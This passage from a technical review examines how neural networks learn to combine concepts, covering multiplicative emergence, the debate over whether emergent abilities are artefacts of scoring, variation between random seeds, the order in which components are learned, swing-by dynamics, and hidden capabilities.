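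Breaking either condition lowered accuracy. Making a few modules more common than the rest did no harm, but making a few of them rare did. A designer therefore doesn't need to balance the modules perfectly, but does need to check how often the rarest one appears.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

All of these accounts predict failure when training never links a component to the others, as in the k = 1 experiment by Uselis and colleagues, where each colour and its one shape form an isolated group. They also all imply that the context in which examples occur matters more than their total number.

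Connected support is necessary in the task that Redhardt and colleagues study, but the shapes experiment shows that it isn't always sufficient. In the adversarial training set, "small" appears with "blue", "blue" with "circle", and "circle" with "large" and "red", so every value is connected to every other. The model still failed because the training examples fit two different rules. An experimenter can look for this ambiguity by writing down simple alternative rules and checking whether each is contradicted by at least one training example.

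The coverage principle and type diversity make different predictions for COGS. "A cat" and "a cat on a mat" have different meanings and require different outputs, so neither can stand in for the other in Chang and colleagues' strict sense, and adding relative clauses doesn't change that. Coverage would therefore predict no benefit from the new kinds of phrase, yet accuracy rose to 92.4%. The principle applies only to generalization by swapping equivalent pieces, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that networks trained on language-like data can generalize in other ways too. Calculating coverage is most useful for arbitrary facts and random tables, where there is no broader pattern to learn.

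The studies disagree most about network size. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalized better, whereas Chang and colleagues found that size hardly changed how fast the need for data grows. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for visual reasoning tasks, reports no noticeable gain on new combinations from increasing models from 1 million to 25 million parameters, with 100,000 training examples in each setting. The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Redhardt and colleagues always combine modules by addition, so a network that has learned to add them can do so in every task. Random tables have no shared operation, and extra neurons can't supply the missing entries. The amount of data may explain the rest, since Redhardt and colleagues saw the benefit of size only when there were enough training tasks. Varying network size and the number of training combinations together,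 on both random tables and modules combined by addition, would separate the two explanations.

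## Measuring whether the ability to combine appears suddenly

In the coloured-shapes experiment, the diffusion model learned to draw small blue triangles last, and seemingly all at once. Okawa and colleagues found that shapes and sizes were roughly correct by the fourth pass through the training data, but the objects were mostly red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, the model began to draw blue objects in the held-out classes at concept distance one. It began to draw small triangles in blue, at distance two, only around the fortieth.

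To find out what held it back, the researchers plotted the three probes separately for this class. Shape and size were right early on, and colour came at the very end. They then combined the probes in two ways. The product of the three probabilities stayed low and suddenly shot up, while their average climbed smoothly. These made-up values show why:

| Stage of training | Shape | Size | Colour | Product | Average |
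|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object still red | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Colour uncertain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Object blue | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In what Okawa and colleagues call multiplicative emergence, a model's overall score stays low until the model learns its weakest component skill, and then the score jumps. They suggest that the same effect explains part of the sudden gains in large models.

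However, once shape and size are close to 1, the product is almost the same as the colour curve, so the sudden rise at the end comes from colour. Multiplication hides only the early progress on shape and size. The hypothesis explains why the model couldn't get the small blue triangle right until it had learned colour, but not why it learned colour so late. The researchers point out that blue was rare in the training data. But if the four training classes were equally common, triangles and small objects were just as rare, so frequency alone can't be the reason.

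### The coin-flip model

Okawa and colleagues also describe the effect with a toy model. In each time step, the network learns a given component with probability p, as if flipping a weighted coin until it lands heads. The chance that t flips all fail is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that the network knows the component by step t is 1 − (1 − p)^t. A composition of n components needs all n coins to have landed heads. If the coins are independent, their chances multiply:

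P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The critical time t* is the first step at which P reaches a chosen threshold P*. Taking the n-th root of both sides and solving for t gives

t* = ln(1 − P*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.1 and a threshold of 50%, a single component takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6 steps, rounded up to 7. For four components, the fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841, so they take ln 0.159 / ln 0.9 = 17.4 steps, rounded up to 18.

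| Components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical time | 7 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 37 |

Each doubling of n adds about the same number of steps, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of n. This happens because all the coins are tossed at the same time. After t steps, an average of n × 0.9^t components are still missing, and this number halves every 6.6 steps. Starting with twice as many components therefore requires about one extra halving. For large n, the formula is close to ln(n / ln 2) / 0.105.

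Okawa and colleagues describe the curves as much sharper for larger n, but on an ordinary time axis they rise later and slightly less steeply. The time taken to rise from 10% to 90% is about 21 steps for one component and 27 for four, and levels off at about 29 for very large n. The flat stretch before the rise keeps getting longer. The curves do look sharper on a logarithmic time axis, because the 90% point comes 22 times as late as the 10% point for one component and only 4.4 times as late for four.

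The formula's smooth curve P is the share of many runs in which the composition has appeared, not the training curve of a single run. In each run of the model, every component goes from absent to present in one step, and the composition appears in full when the last component does. So the model assumes that components appear suddenly and doesn't explain why they do.

### Testing the assumptions

Part of the multiplicative effect comes from the scoring, which multiplies the probe outputs for shape, size and colour whatever the network does. Only the timing of the three curves is a finding about the network.

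Multiplying components can turn a steady climb into something like a jump, but only if the components don't slow down as they approach perfection. If four components improve in step along the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, their product rises from 10% to 90% in 77% of the time that a single component takes. With any number of components, the figure never falls below about 70%. If the components improve in a straight line instead, the product of four takes about half as long as a single component, and the product of 30 about a tenth as long.

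The coin-flip model has two further assumptions, which Okawa and colleagues state openly: the network learns the components independently and never forgets them. Changing the first one changes the critical time a great deal. These are the results for four components, again with p = 0.1:

| How the network learns the components | Steps until half of all runs can compose | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
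| All together, on one shared coin flip | 7 | none |
| Independently, side by side | 18 | logarithmic |
| One after another | 37 | proportional |

If a model learns a composition at the same time as its component skills, there is no delay to explain. The result is then not evidence for the multiplicative account, even if performance on the composition jumps sharply.

Some evidence supports the opposite case. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one, and the rarer task took about twice as long in total, rather than ten times as long. They call this the domino effect and explain it as competition between the tasks over how the weights change, with the common task determining nearly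 all of the change until its error is close to zero. When tasks are learned one after another, their waiting times add up, so logarithmic growth no longer follows.

Forgetting also matters. If a network has a 2% chance per step of losing each component it has learned, it will eventually have any given component about 83% of the time (0.1 / 0.12). It will have all four only 48% of the time, so the composition never reaches the 50% threshold. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to take forgetting seriously. It analyses a simplified version of the shapes task and predicts that progress on a concept can reverse during training, with the test loss falling and rising more than once.

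A network can learn individual skills and still fail to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests for this by comparing accuracy on a pair of skills with the product of their separate accuracies. Each skill is a block of 20 learned input vectors placed in front of the text that a frozen language model reads. For example, one block shifts the digits of 26647378 to give 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. Most blocks worked almost perfectly alone, so the product predicts high accuracy on pairs. But average accuracy was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply both blocks in a single call, compared with 88–100% when it applied them in two calls. All 27 pairs of digit skills scored significantly below the product.

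The researchers trained these blocks separately and never next to one another, which makes the test harder than training a single network on everything. The same digit blocks combined well with operations seen in training. Still, the coin-flip model has no term for learning to combine, which was nearly all of the difficulty in this experiment.

### The objection that the measure creates the jump

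Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same arithmetic to reach a very different conclusion. They were writing about jumps that appear as models grow, such as those Wei and colleagues had collected. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p improves smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is roughly p^L. For five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

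To check whether the ability appears suddenly, researchers tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy jumped as model size increased. But when the researchers counted the edits needed to correct the same outputs, performance improved steadily. A larger test set also showed that small models, which had seemed to score zero, were above chance.

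On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had labelled emergent appeared under two measures, exact match and picking the right multiple-choice option. The researchers also produced an apparent jump by changing how they scored a task. Transformers of increasing size got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when a sequence of characters counted as correct only if every character was right.

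The formula p^L is the product score from the shapes experiment, applied to tokens instead of concepts. Both teams agree that the product jumps and the average doesn't, but Schaeffer and colleagues consider the jump an artefact, while Okawa and colleagues call the smooth average deceptive.

The argument for using the product is that a composition succeeds only if every part is right. A small red triangle has two of the three properties requested in "small blue triangle", but it still fails the request, and a program with one wrong line may do nothing useful. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they don't claim that real jumps are impossible. This argument justifies using the product to measure success, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened in the network.

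The phrase "every part" also needs care, because a network may not use the parts the experimenter has in mind. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed language models through training on tasks such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it got there before one part, and in three before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter, so the separate test of that component may have been harder than it looked.

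A second reply is that the smooth measures are badly chosen. Lubana and colleagues give the example of 10 + 11, where the answers 22 and 11 are both one edit away from 21, although 22 is off by one and 11 by ten. This is a fair criticism of counting edits, but numerical error is also a graded measure, and the example doesn't show that it would change suddenly during training.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps on multiple-choice tasks. With four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though neither has learned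 anything about the questions. A smooth curve may therefore include gains unrelated to the ability under study.

The strongest reply is that some jumps remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and a task about the periodic table among the cases where breaks remain. Lubana and colleagues cite studies in which continuous measures change abruptly just as a model acquires an ability. Their own definition of emergence also requires several tasks to improve together. The experiments on training loss below show abrupt changes in a continuous measure directly.

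### Variation between random seeds

Most of the curves in this dispute come from one trained model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained 200 transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40.

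At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs rose much more gradually. A researcher with one run per size could have found either a sudden gain or a steady one, depending on the seeds.

This third explanation of jumps fits neither side of the metric dispute. The jump is real, because each network more or less has the ability or lacks it. But the ability doesn't appear at a fixed size, because size changes the probability that a run succeeds. The one real threshold was the size at which the cluster of successful runs abruptly appeared. This was three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

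Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters by replacing it with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously. The two clusters remained. The researchers also found clusters in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after randomly resetting its last attention layer and its output layer and training it further on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the right format. At 10% there were two clusters, and above 20% every run scored around chance or better. Among the weak runs, the loss showed clusters that accuracy had hidden. All the Qwen runs share most of their pretrained weights, however, so they provide little evidence about how much full training runs of a large model would differ.

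Seeds also affect when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, runs of the same size succeeded at widely different times, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next. But the later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that took several hundred steps would also look like a jump. The main tests also used only one prompt for each task.

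These results are the proper test of the coin-flip formula, which predicts the share of runs that have learned a composition by a given step. With enough seeds, an experimenter can measure that share for each component and for the composition. If the network learns components A and B independently, the share of runs that have learned both by that step should equal the product of the shares for A and B. If it is higher, runs that have learned one component are more likely to have learned the other.

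### Sudden drops in the loss

On small artificial tasks, the loss often doesn't fall smoothly, contrary to what Schaeffer and colleagues assume. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. They used new examples in every batch. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch, then dropped sharply as accuracy jumped.

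Partial progress improves the score so little because of the task itself, not the scoring method. Both numbers run from 1 to 16, so knowing one of them rules out only one of the 17 possible remainders. The network therefore needs both before its predictions improve noticeably, even on a continuous measure.

The network was already learning during the plateau, so an abrupt drop in loss doesn't mean that a network learned everything abruptly. It soon got the first output right, which is just a copy of the first number. The share of its attention on the relevant positions also rose steadily while the loss barely moved. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by ten from the start of training, the network learned faster. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, report a similar pattern on ten algorithmic tasks. They used probes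 to find useful internal features that formed while the loss was flat, and disrupting a single feature could badly damage performance.

A smooth average curve can also hide sudden jumps. If ten skills each jump from 0 to 1, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their average rises by 0.1 each time, which can look like a straight line when plotted. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by grouping examples whose losses fell at the same time. On sums of three-digit numbers, the groups matched the position of the digit being predicted. When they also split each loss change by the direction in which the weights had moved, they could see when the network learned to carry.

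Baherwani and colleagues saw the steps directly in a task where each of 16 output bits depends on three input bits. The total loss fell in a series of drops, each caused by the network learning a particular output bit. Different seeds learned the bits in different orders, so averaging over seeds would have blurred the steps even more.

### Which curves to report together

No single curve can separate these explanations, but a small set can:

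| Curve | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on each component alone | whether the network has the parts |
| Accuracy on each component within the held-out composition | which part is the bottleneck |
| Share of outputs that are completely right | when the composition becomes usable |
| Product of the accuracies on the components alone | how much of the failure comes from combining |
| Loss on the held-out composition, split by token or skill | whether a jump survives a continuous measure |
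| Every seed as its own line, with the share of runs above a threshold | whether runs jump at different times |

The score for fully correct outputs should come from judging each output as a whole, because multiplying probe outputs would assume the relationship that the experiment is meant to test. For images, the fraction on which all three probes pick the right value is better than the product of the probes' average scores, because it measures how often the right properties occur together in one image.

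The test set has to be large enough to detect weak performance. If a network gets 30% of symbols right and its errors are independent, it will get only 0.07% of six-symbol strings completely right, so it will score zero on a test of 1,000 strings about half the time. Checkpoints should be close together around the rise in accuracy, and any plot with a logarithmic time axis should appear beside one with a linear time axis.

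The number of seeds needed depends on how rare success is. If one run in five learns the composition, ten runs will all fail about 11% of the time, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the network can't learn it. With 30 runs, the risk is about 0.1%.

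## Tracking the order in which components and combinations are learned

Okawa and colleagues' diffusion model learned classes roughly in order of concept distance. It learned the four training classes first, then the held-out classes at distance one (around the twentieth pass through the data), and finally the small blue triangle at distance two (around the fortieth). Adding a fourth concept, a white or black background, extended the sequence to distance three.

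Distance can't fully explain the order of learning, because changing any concept adds the same distance, even if some concepts are harder to change than others. Small red triangles and large blue triangles are both at distance one. But the model got shapes and sizes right long before colours, so it could probably draw small red triangles well before large blue ones. Okawa and colleagues offer distance only as a baseline.

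In this design, classes at a greater distance also combine more rare values. With equal numbers of the four training classes, blue, small and triangular objects are equally rare. The held-out classes at distance one combine two of these rare values, and the class at distance two combines all three. An experimenter could separate the effects of distance and rarity by tripling the number of large blue circles. Half of the training objects would then be blue, but every distance would stay the same.

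Okawa and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, suggests that how often a concept appears in the data can matter more than a class's distance from the training classes. The concepts were gender, smiling and hair colour. The model mostly learned the classes at distance one before the class at distance two, but it learned one of them before the training classes. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of women in the data, since the model learned to generate female faces sooner than male ones.

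### When longer chains come first

Ramesh and colleagues trained transformers in the step-by-step format and plotted accuracy separately for chains of each length. When the training data contained the single functions and a few longer chains, the network learned short chains before long ones. With 25 random chains, it was initially better at long chains than short ones, and with 50 random chains there was no clear order. They conclude that the order depends entirely on the training data.

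Concept distance, counted as the number of positions in which two chains differ, fits the first result but not the second. In the first, a chain of k functions is k − 1 changes away from the nearest single-function chain, so longer chains are farther from the training data. In the second, the training set is random and the identity is one of five equally likely choices at each position, so the training set is on average as close to short chains as to long ones.

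The amount of copying is a more likely reason. In a short chain, most of the five steps copy the string unchanged. Random training sets contain few short chains, so the network gets little practice at copying a string several times in a row.

The order seen in one run may also be due to the random seed, as it was for the output bits in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues. Claiming that the data determined the order requires seeing the same order in several runs with different seeds.

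### How strongly each concept shows in the data

Park and colleagues changed the order of learning by varying the concept signal, or how strongly the image responds to a change in one concept. The signal matters because the training loss grows roughly with the square of the pixel error, and a network that ignores colour gets the pixels of every blue object wrong. Red and blue differ by 0.8 in the red and blue channels in the strong-colour data, but by 0.2 in the weak-colour data, where drawing the wrong colour therefore adds about a sixteenth as much to the loss.

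The researchers varied the colour difference between red and blue circles and the size difference between large and small ones. They measured how fast the network learned each concept, colour or size, as 1 divided by the number of training steps it needed to reach 80% accuracy on the held-out small blue circles. The network learned a concept faster when the difference was larger. In a version with background colour as a third concept, increasing the difference for one concept mainly sped up learning of that concept and changed the speeds for the others only slightly.

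### The path to an unseen combination

Park and colleagues plotted the network's progress during training as a path on a graph, with colour on one axis and size on the other. The path for the held-out class, "small blue circle", bent towards a training class before turning to its target. The network first drew small red circles when size had the stronger signal, and large blue circles when colour did. Both training classes are at distance one from the target, so the concept with the stronger signal determines which one the network draws first.

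Park and colleagues call this "concept memorization". The path later turned sharply towards the small blue circle. The more unequal the two signals were, the closer the path came to the training class and the longer the network took to reach the target. If a developer stops training too early, the model may therefore respond to an unfamiliar prompt with the most similar class from its training.

The turn doesn't stand out on ordinary plots of loss or accuracy. Park and colleagues argue that it marks the moment when the network becomes able to combine the two concepts, because interventions on the network begin to work at about the same time. Each point on the path averages probe outputs over 32 images and five runs, so a point halfway between red and blue could mean that every circle is purple, or that half are red and half are blue. The researchers also plotted four seeds separately and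 found consistent paths, but one would have to look at the images to tell purple circles from a mixture.

The team describes the path with a simple formula in which the output is drawn towards a target. For the stronger concept, the target is correct from the start. For the weaker one, it slides from the wrong value, 0, to the right value, 1, along the curve

target(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

where t̂ is the time at which the network learns that concept. (The published equation attaches the sliding target to the stronger concept, which would produce no turn, so its two cases seem to be the wrong way round.) The formula reproduces the shape of the paths, but it assumes both the detour and its timing, so it doesn't explain either.

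Park and colleagues saw a similar but incomplete path with faces. They trained a model on unsmiling men, smiling men and unsmiling women, then asked it for smiling women. It generated unsmiling women at first and later moved towards smiling women, but hadn't fully reached them after two million training steps. Gender presumably has the stronger signal, although nobody can calculate signal strength without knowing the process that generated the photographs.

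### The identity mapping task

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* replaces images with points because the mathematics of a real diffusion model is too complicated to solve. If a perfect generator receives the numbers for "small" and "blue", and perfect probes then measure its image, the probes will return the same numbers. The generator and probes together therefore act as an identity function. In the structured identity mapping task, a network learns that function directly.

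With two concepts, the training data form two Gaussian clusters (clouds of normally distributed points). One has its centre at (μ₁, 0) and the other at (0, μ₂). The test point is (μ₁, μ₂), which combines the two. The distance μₖ stands for the concept signal, and the standard deviation σₖ describes how varied the data are along axis k. For s clusters of n points each, the loss is

L = (1/2sn) Σ ‖f(x) − x‖²

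where f(x) is the network's output for the point x. A linear network that reproduces both axes perfectly will also reproduce their sum, so the task is more useful for studying the route to generalization than for finding out whether a network will generalize at all.

#### One layer

A one-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W. If the initial weights are small, its output at the test point along axis k after training time t is approximately

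(1 − e^(−aₖt)) μₖ, with aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

With μ = (1, 2) and σ = 0.05 on both axes, the learning rates are a₁ = 0.50 and a₂ = 2.00, so doubling a concept's signal quadruples its learning rate. At t = 1, the output is about (0.39, 1.73). The network has covered most of the distance on the second axis but less than half on the first, so its path bends towards the training cluster at (0, 2).

The formula also accounts for the observed slowdown near the target. The remaining error shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, so going from 90% to 99% of the target takes as long as reaching 90% did.

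This simple model also connects signal with rarity. The factor 1/s is each cluster's share of the training data. If cluster k has share πₖ instead, the same calculation gives aₖ = σₖ² + πₖμₖ². When σₖ is small, cutting a concept's share to a quarter slows learning as much as halving its signal. In the model, the rare colours in Okawa and colleagues' experiment therefore have the same kind of effect as the faint colours in Park and colleagues' experiment.

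The effect of variety is harder to interpret. Raising σₖ also makes aₖ larger, and the researchers found that enough variety in the weaker concept could reverse the order. But raising σ₁ spreads out both clusters along the first axis. In the example above, the weaker concept comes first only if σ₁ exceeds about 1.2. The cluster centred on (0, 2) then extends well past the test point (1, 2), so the point is no longer a new combination and, as the researchers acknowledge, the test is no longer out-of-distribution. Variety could reverse the order in a test on a new combination only if the two signals were closer in strength.

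#### Two layers

In the one-layer network, the outputs for the two concepts develop independently and the output path never reverses. In deeper networks, the output moves towards the test point, turns towards a training cluster, and then turns back. The researchers call this swing-by dynamics and explain it using a two-layer network, f(x) = UUᵀx, in which a single matrix U serves as both layers.

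Call the stronger concept size and the weaker one colour, with the same signals as before (2 for size and 1 for colour). Three numbers in the matrix W = UUᵀ determine the output. The size weight passes size from input to output, the colour weight does the same for colour, and the mixing weight leaks each concept into the other. The correct values are 1, 1 and 0. All three start close to zero, and the stages are as follows:

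1. **Approach.** At first, the size weight grows at a rate of 2a₂ = 4, the mixing weight at a₁ + a₂ = 2.5 and the colour weight at 2a₁ = 1. If the mixing weight happens to start positive, it turns some of the size input into colour output. That is a mistake, but the test point has both properties, so the mistake moves the output closer to the target.
2. **Veer.** Once the size weight is near 1, the mixing weight's growth rate becomes (a₁ − a₂)/2 = −0.75, and the leak shrinks. The colour output falls back before the colour weight has grown enough to replace it. The path turns towards the training cluster that has size but no colour, and the test loss rises.
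3. **Return.** The colour weight finally grows to 1, and the output reaches the target.

The training loss falls throughout. The leak was always an error on the training data, and training removes it once the larger error, which is in size, is gone. A researcher who looked only at the test point would see an ability appear, fade and come back, although the early success did not come from combining the two concepts.

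The mixing weight is as likely to start negative as positive, and when it starts negative, it doesn't produce the early approach. The effect was strongest in networks with several layers and data with few dimensions, and weak when the data had 64 dimensions. The researchers also produced examples with more concepts in which the test loss fell three or four separate times, but only by choosing the signal strengths and random seeds carefully.

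They also found a case in which the network never recovered. With three concepts of strength 0.7, 1.7 and 3, a mixing weight grew enough to suppress the weakest concept's own weight before that weight could grow. The network combined only two of the three concepts. It couldn't reproduce the third even on its own, so this was more a failure to learn a component than a failure to compose.

#### The check in a diffusion model

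To test the theory on images, the researchers trained a diffusion model on the same three classes of circle that Park and colleagues used, with diameters of 70% and 30% of the image's width. They varied the difference between red and blue from 0.2 to 0.7 and asked the model for small blue circles, the held-out class. Changing this difference reversed the order in which the model learned colour and size. The error on the held-out class fell, rose and fell again, and progress slowed roughly exponentially towards the end.

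The temporary rise in error is the most informative of these results, because the theory predicted it and it is inconsistent with the one-layer account. But the researchers didn't measure anything in the diffusion model that corresponds to the mixing weight, so the experiment supports the predicted path more directly than the proposed cause.

### Grammar rules from local to global

The parts of a sentence are nested, unlike colour and size, which are independent. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied nesting by training diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one symbol and replaces it with s symbols from the level below, then replaces each of those in the same way until it reaches the bottom level. With s = 2 and three levels, the finished string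 has eight symbols. Each symbol has m possible replacements, called synonyms, and no two symbols share a replacement.

The researchers generated 1,024 strings from each trained model and checked how many obeyed the rules at each level. The models learned the lowest level first. Models trained on a moderate amount of data produced strings whose short pieces were valid but didn't belong together. The order was the same whether the models went through a fixed dataset repeatedly or received new strings at every step.

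Favero and colleagues explain the order by how easily a network can detect each rule. Two synonyms come from the same symbol, so they appear in the same surroundings, and a network can use this to group them. Once it treats them as one unit, it can look for patterns among the larger units. But the higher the level, the weaker the evidence. For v symbols per level, the correlation that reveals a rule at level ℓ has a typical size of 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)). In a training set of P strings, random fluctuations have a typical size of 1/√(v²mP). The network can detect the rule when the two are about equal, which gives

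P ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1)

With ten symbols per level and ten synonyms per symbol, that is about 10,000 strings for level two and 100,000 for level three. Level one is easier because the network can memorize the roughly v × m valid pieces. Each extra level multiplies the string's length by s and the data required by m, so the data required grows as a power of the length, not exponentially.

In the experiments, the data needed to learn the highest rules grew with m at about the predicted rate, as did the data needed by a simple clustering program that used only the correlations. This agreement is good evidence that the correlations limit how fast the model learns, though a different method that relied on the same correlations might need just as much data. Favero and colleagues sampled their training strings at random instead of holding out particular combinations. They checked that the models weren't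 just repeating training strings, but the experiment shows when new strings become grammatical, not when a model can first produce a specific combination missing from its training data.

### Arithmetic from the top digit down

People usually add from right to left, because each column may carry into the next. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found that transformers learn the digits in the opposite order. They trained networks with about ten million parameters on sums of four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and tracked the errors in each digit of the answer. The thousands digit improved first, followed by the hundreds, tens and units. When the networks had to write the answer backwards, which suits right-to-left addition better, they still learned the thousands digit first and took longer to learn overall.

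The explanation uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The hundreds digit of one of the four numbers gives some information about the thousands digit of the total, because larger numbers tend to have larger totals. No single input digit gives any information about the other digits of the answer. For example, if one number ends in 7, the total is still equally likely to end in any digit.

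Knowing the carries changes this. For simplicity, suppose there are only two numbers and nothing carries in from the right. If one number has a 7 in some column, the answer's digit there must be between 0 and 6 if the column produces a carry, and 7, 8 or 9 if it doesn't. The thousands digit of the total is the carry from the hundreds column, so learning it makes the hundreds digit easier to learn. The same then happens one column to the right.

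Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have made training too noisy, so the researchers ran a second test with correct answers but removed the thousands digit from the loss. The other three digits stayed near 90% error, the rate for random guessing. The network wrote the thousands digit last in this test, so it couldn't have been reading that digit to work out the others. More likely, learning to predict the thousands digit creates internal features that the lower digits need.

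Networks trained to multiply by a single digit learned the digits of the answer in a different order. They learned the units digit early, while also learning the other digits from the highest place down. The units digit of a product depends on only two input digits, and knowing just one of them can help, because if either is even, the product is even. This fits the idea that networks first learn whatever is easiest to predict from the data.

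Skills that develop at the same time can also interfere with one another. In one task, a network had to decide whether the first of two four-digit numbers was larger, smaller or equal. It began to answer correctly on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, got worse at them around step 200, while it was learning to answer "equal", and later recovered. This is another temporary loss of accuracy, but it was caused by competition between two answers rather than a leak between two concepts.

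In a sorting task, the network learned early on to tell three-digit from four-digit numbers, then learned to compare all four digit positions at once. It sometimes swapped digits between numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, a typical error would be to return 6582 and 6689, with the last digits swapped. Such errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when the second and last digits gave opposite orders, as they do here, and in 3.6% when they gave the same order.

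The top-down order for addition also appeared in networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters and with several position encodings. Training the networks to write out intermediate steps changed the order but didn't make it right-to-left. These experiments test addition mostly on new numbers from the same distribution, so they show the order in which a network learns the parts of a familiar task, but not when it can combine those parts in ways absent from training.

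### Composition before analogy

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares composition with analogy in a single task. The task has two groups of entities with matching relations. If relation 17 leads from A to B in the first group, it also leads from A′ to B′ in the second. The training data contain single facts (A, relation 17, B), two-step facts (A, relation 17, relation 4, C) and analogies that match an entity with its counterpart (A, f, A′). The researchers withheld some two-step facts and some analogies from training.

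A one-layer transformer first memorized the training facts, then learned to answer the withheld two-step questions (composition), and finally learned to complete the withheld analogies. With more entities, analogy took longer to learn relative to composition. The model never learned analogy with only 100 relations, probably because it needs varied relations to tell the entities' roles apart. It also didn't learn analogy when training left out 90% of the analogies.

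Composition came before analogy, but analogy doesn't seem to have depended on it. Withholding more of the two-step facts delayed composition but had little effect on analogy, and withholding more of the analogies had little effect on composition.

Analogy also depended more on the training setup. Moderate weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made analogy appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevented analogy but not composition. Networks with a width of 128 or 256 learned analogies more reliably than narrower or wider ones. Deeper networks did poorly until the researchers adjusted the learning rate. Analogy was the last ability to appear, and in some runs with 1,000 relations the network later lost it.

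Small samples in the default design weaken the evidence for the three stages. The 20 entities form two groups of ten, which gives only ten analogies. Withholding 10% of them leaves one test question per run, and the researchers averaged over only three runs.

The two-step questions may also be too easy. The default design has 10,000 relation labels for the 90 ordered pairs of entities in a group, so almost every label belongs to a single pair. The second relation in a question therefore leaves one possible answer in each group, and the first entity identifies the group, so a network can answer without working out the intermediate entity. This would explain why Minegishi and colleagues found that composition closely followed accuracy on the training data. Using 200 entities and 1,000 relations would address both problems. Each label would apply to about ten pairs per group, and withholding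 a tenth of the analogies would leave ten to test.

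## Testing for abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A training curve shows when a network starts to respond correctly to a prompt, but the network may have been able to produce the right response for some time before that. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (using it in a particular situation). Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who almost always speaks one language. Someone who heard only that person's everyday conversation wouldn't discover the other language.

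Language models show a similar difference. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested knowledge of grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked models which sentence was more grammatical, and separately checked which one the models gave the higher probability. Models did worse when they had to answer the question. Across this and three other kinds of task, the gap between harder and easier ways of testing was widest in small models and in models with little training. Comparing probabilities doesn't change the model, so it can't have supplied the missing knowledge. Most other tests for hidden capabilities do change something, in the input or inside the network, which makes them harder to interpret.

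### The test on coloured circles

Park and colleagues' test compares three ways of asking for the same held-out class, small blue circles:

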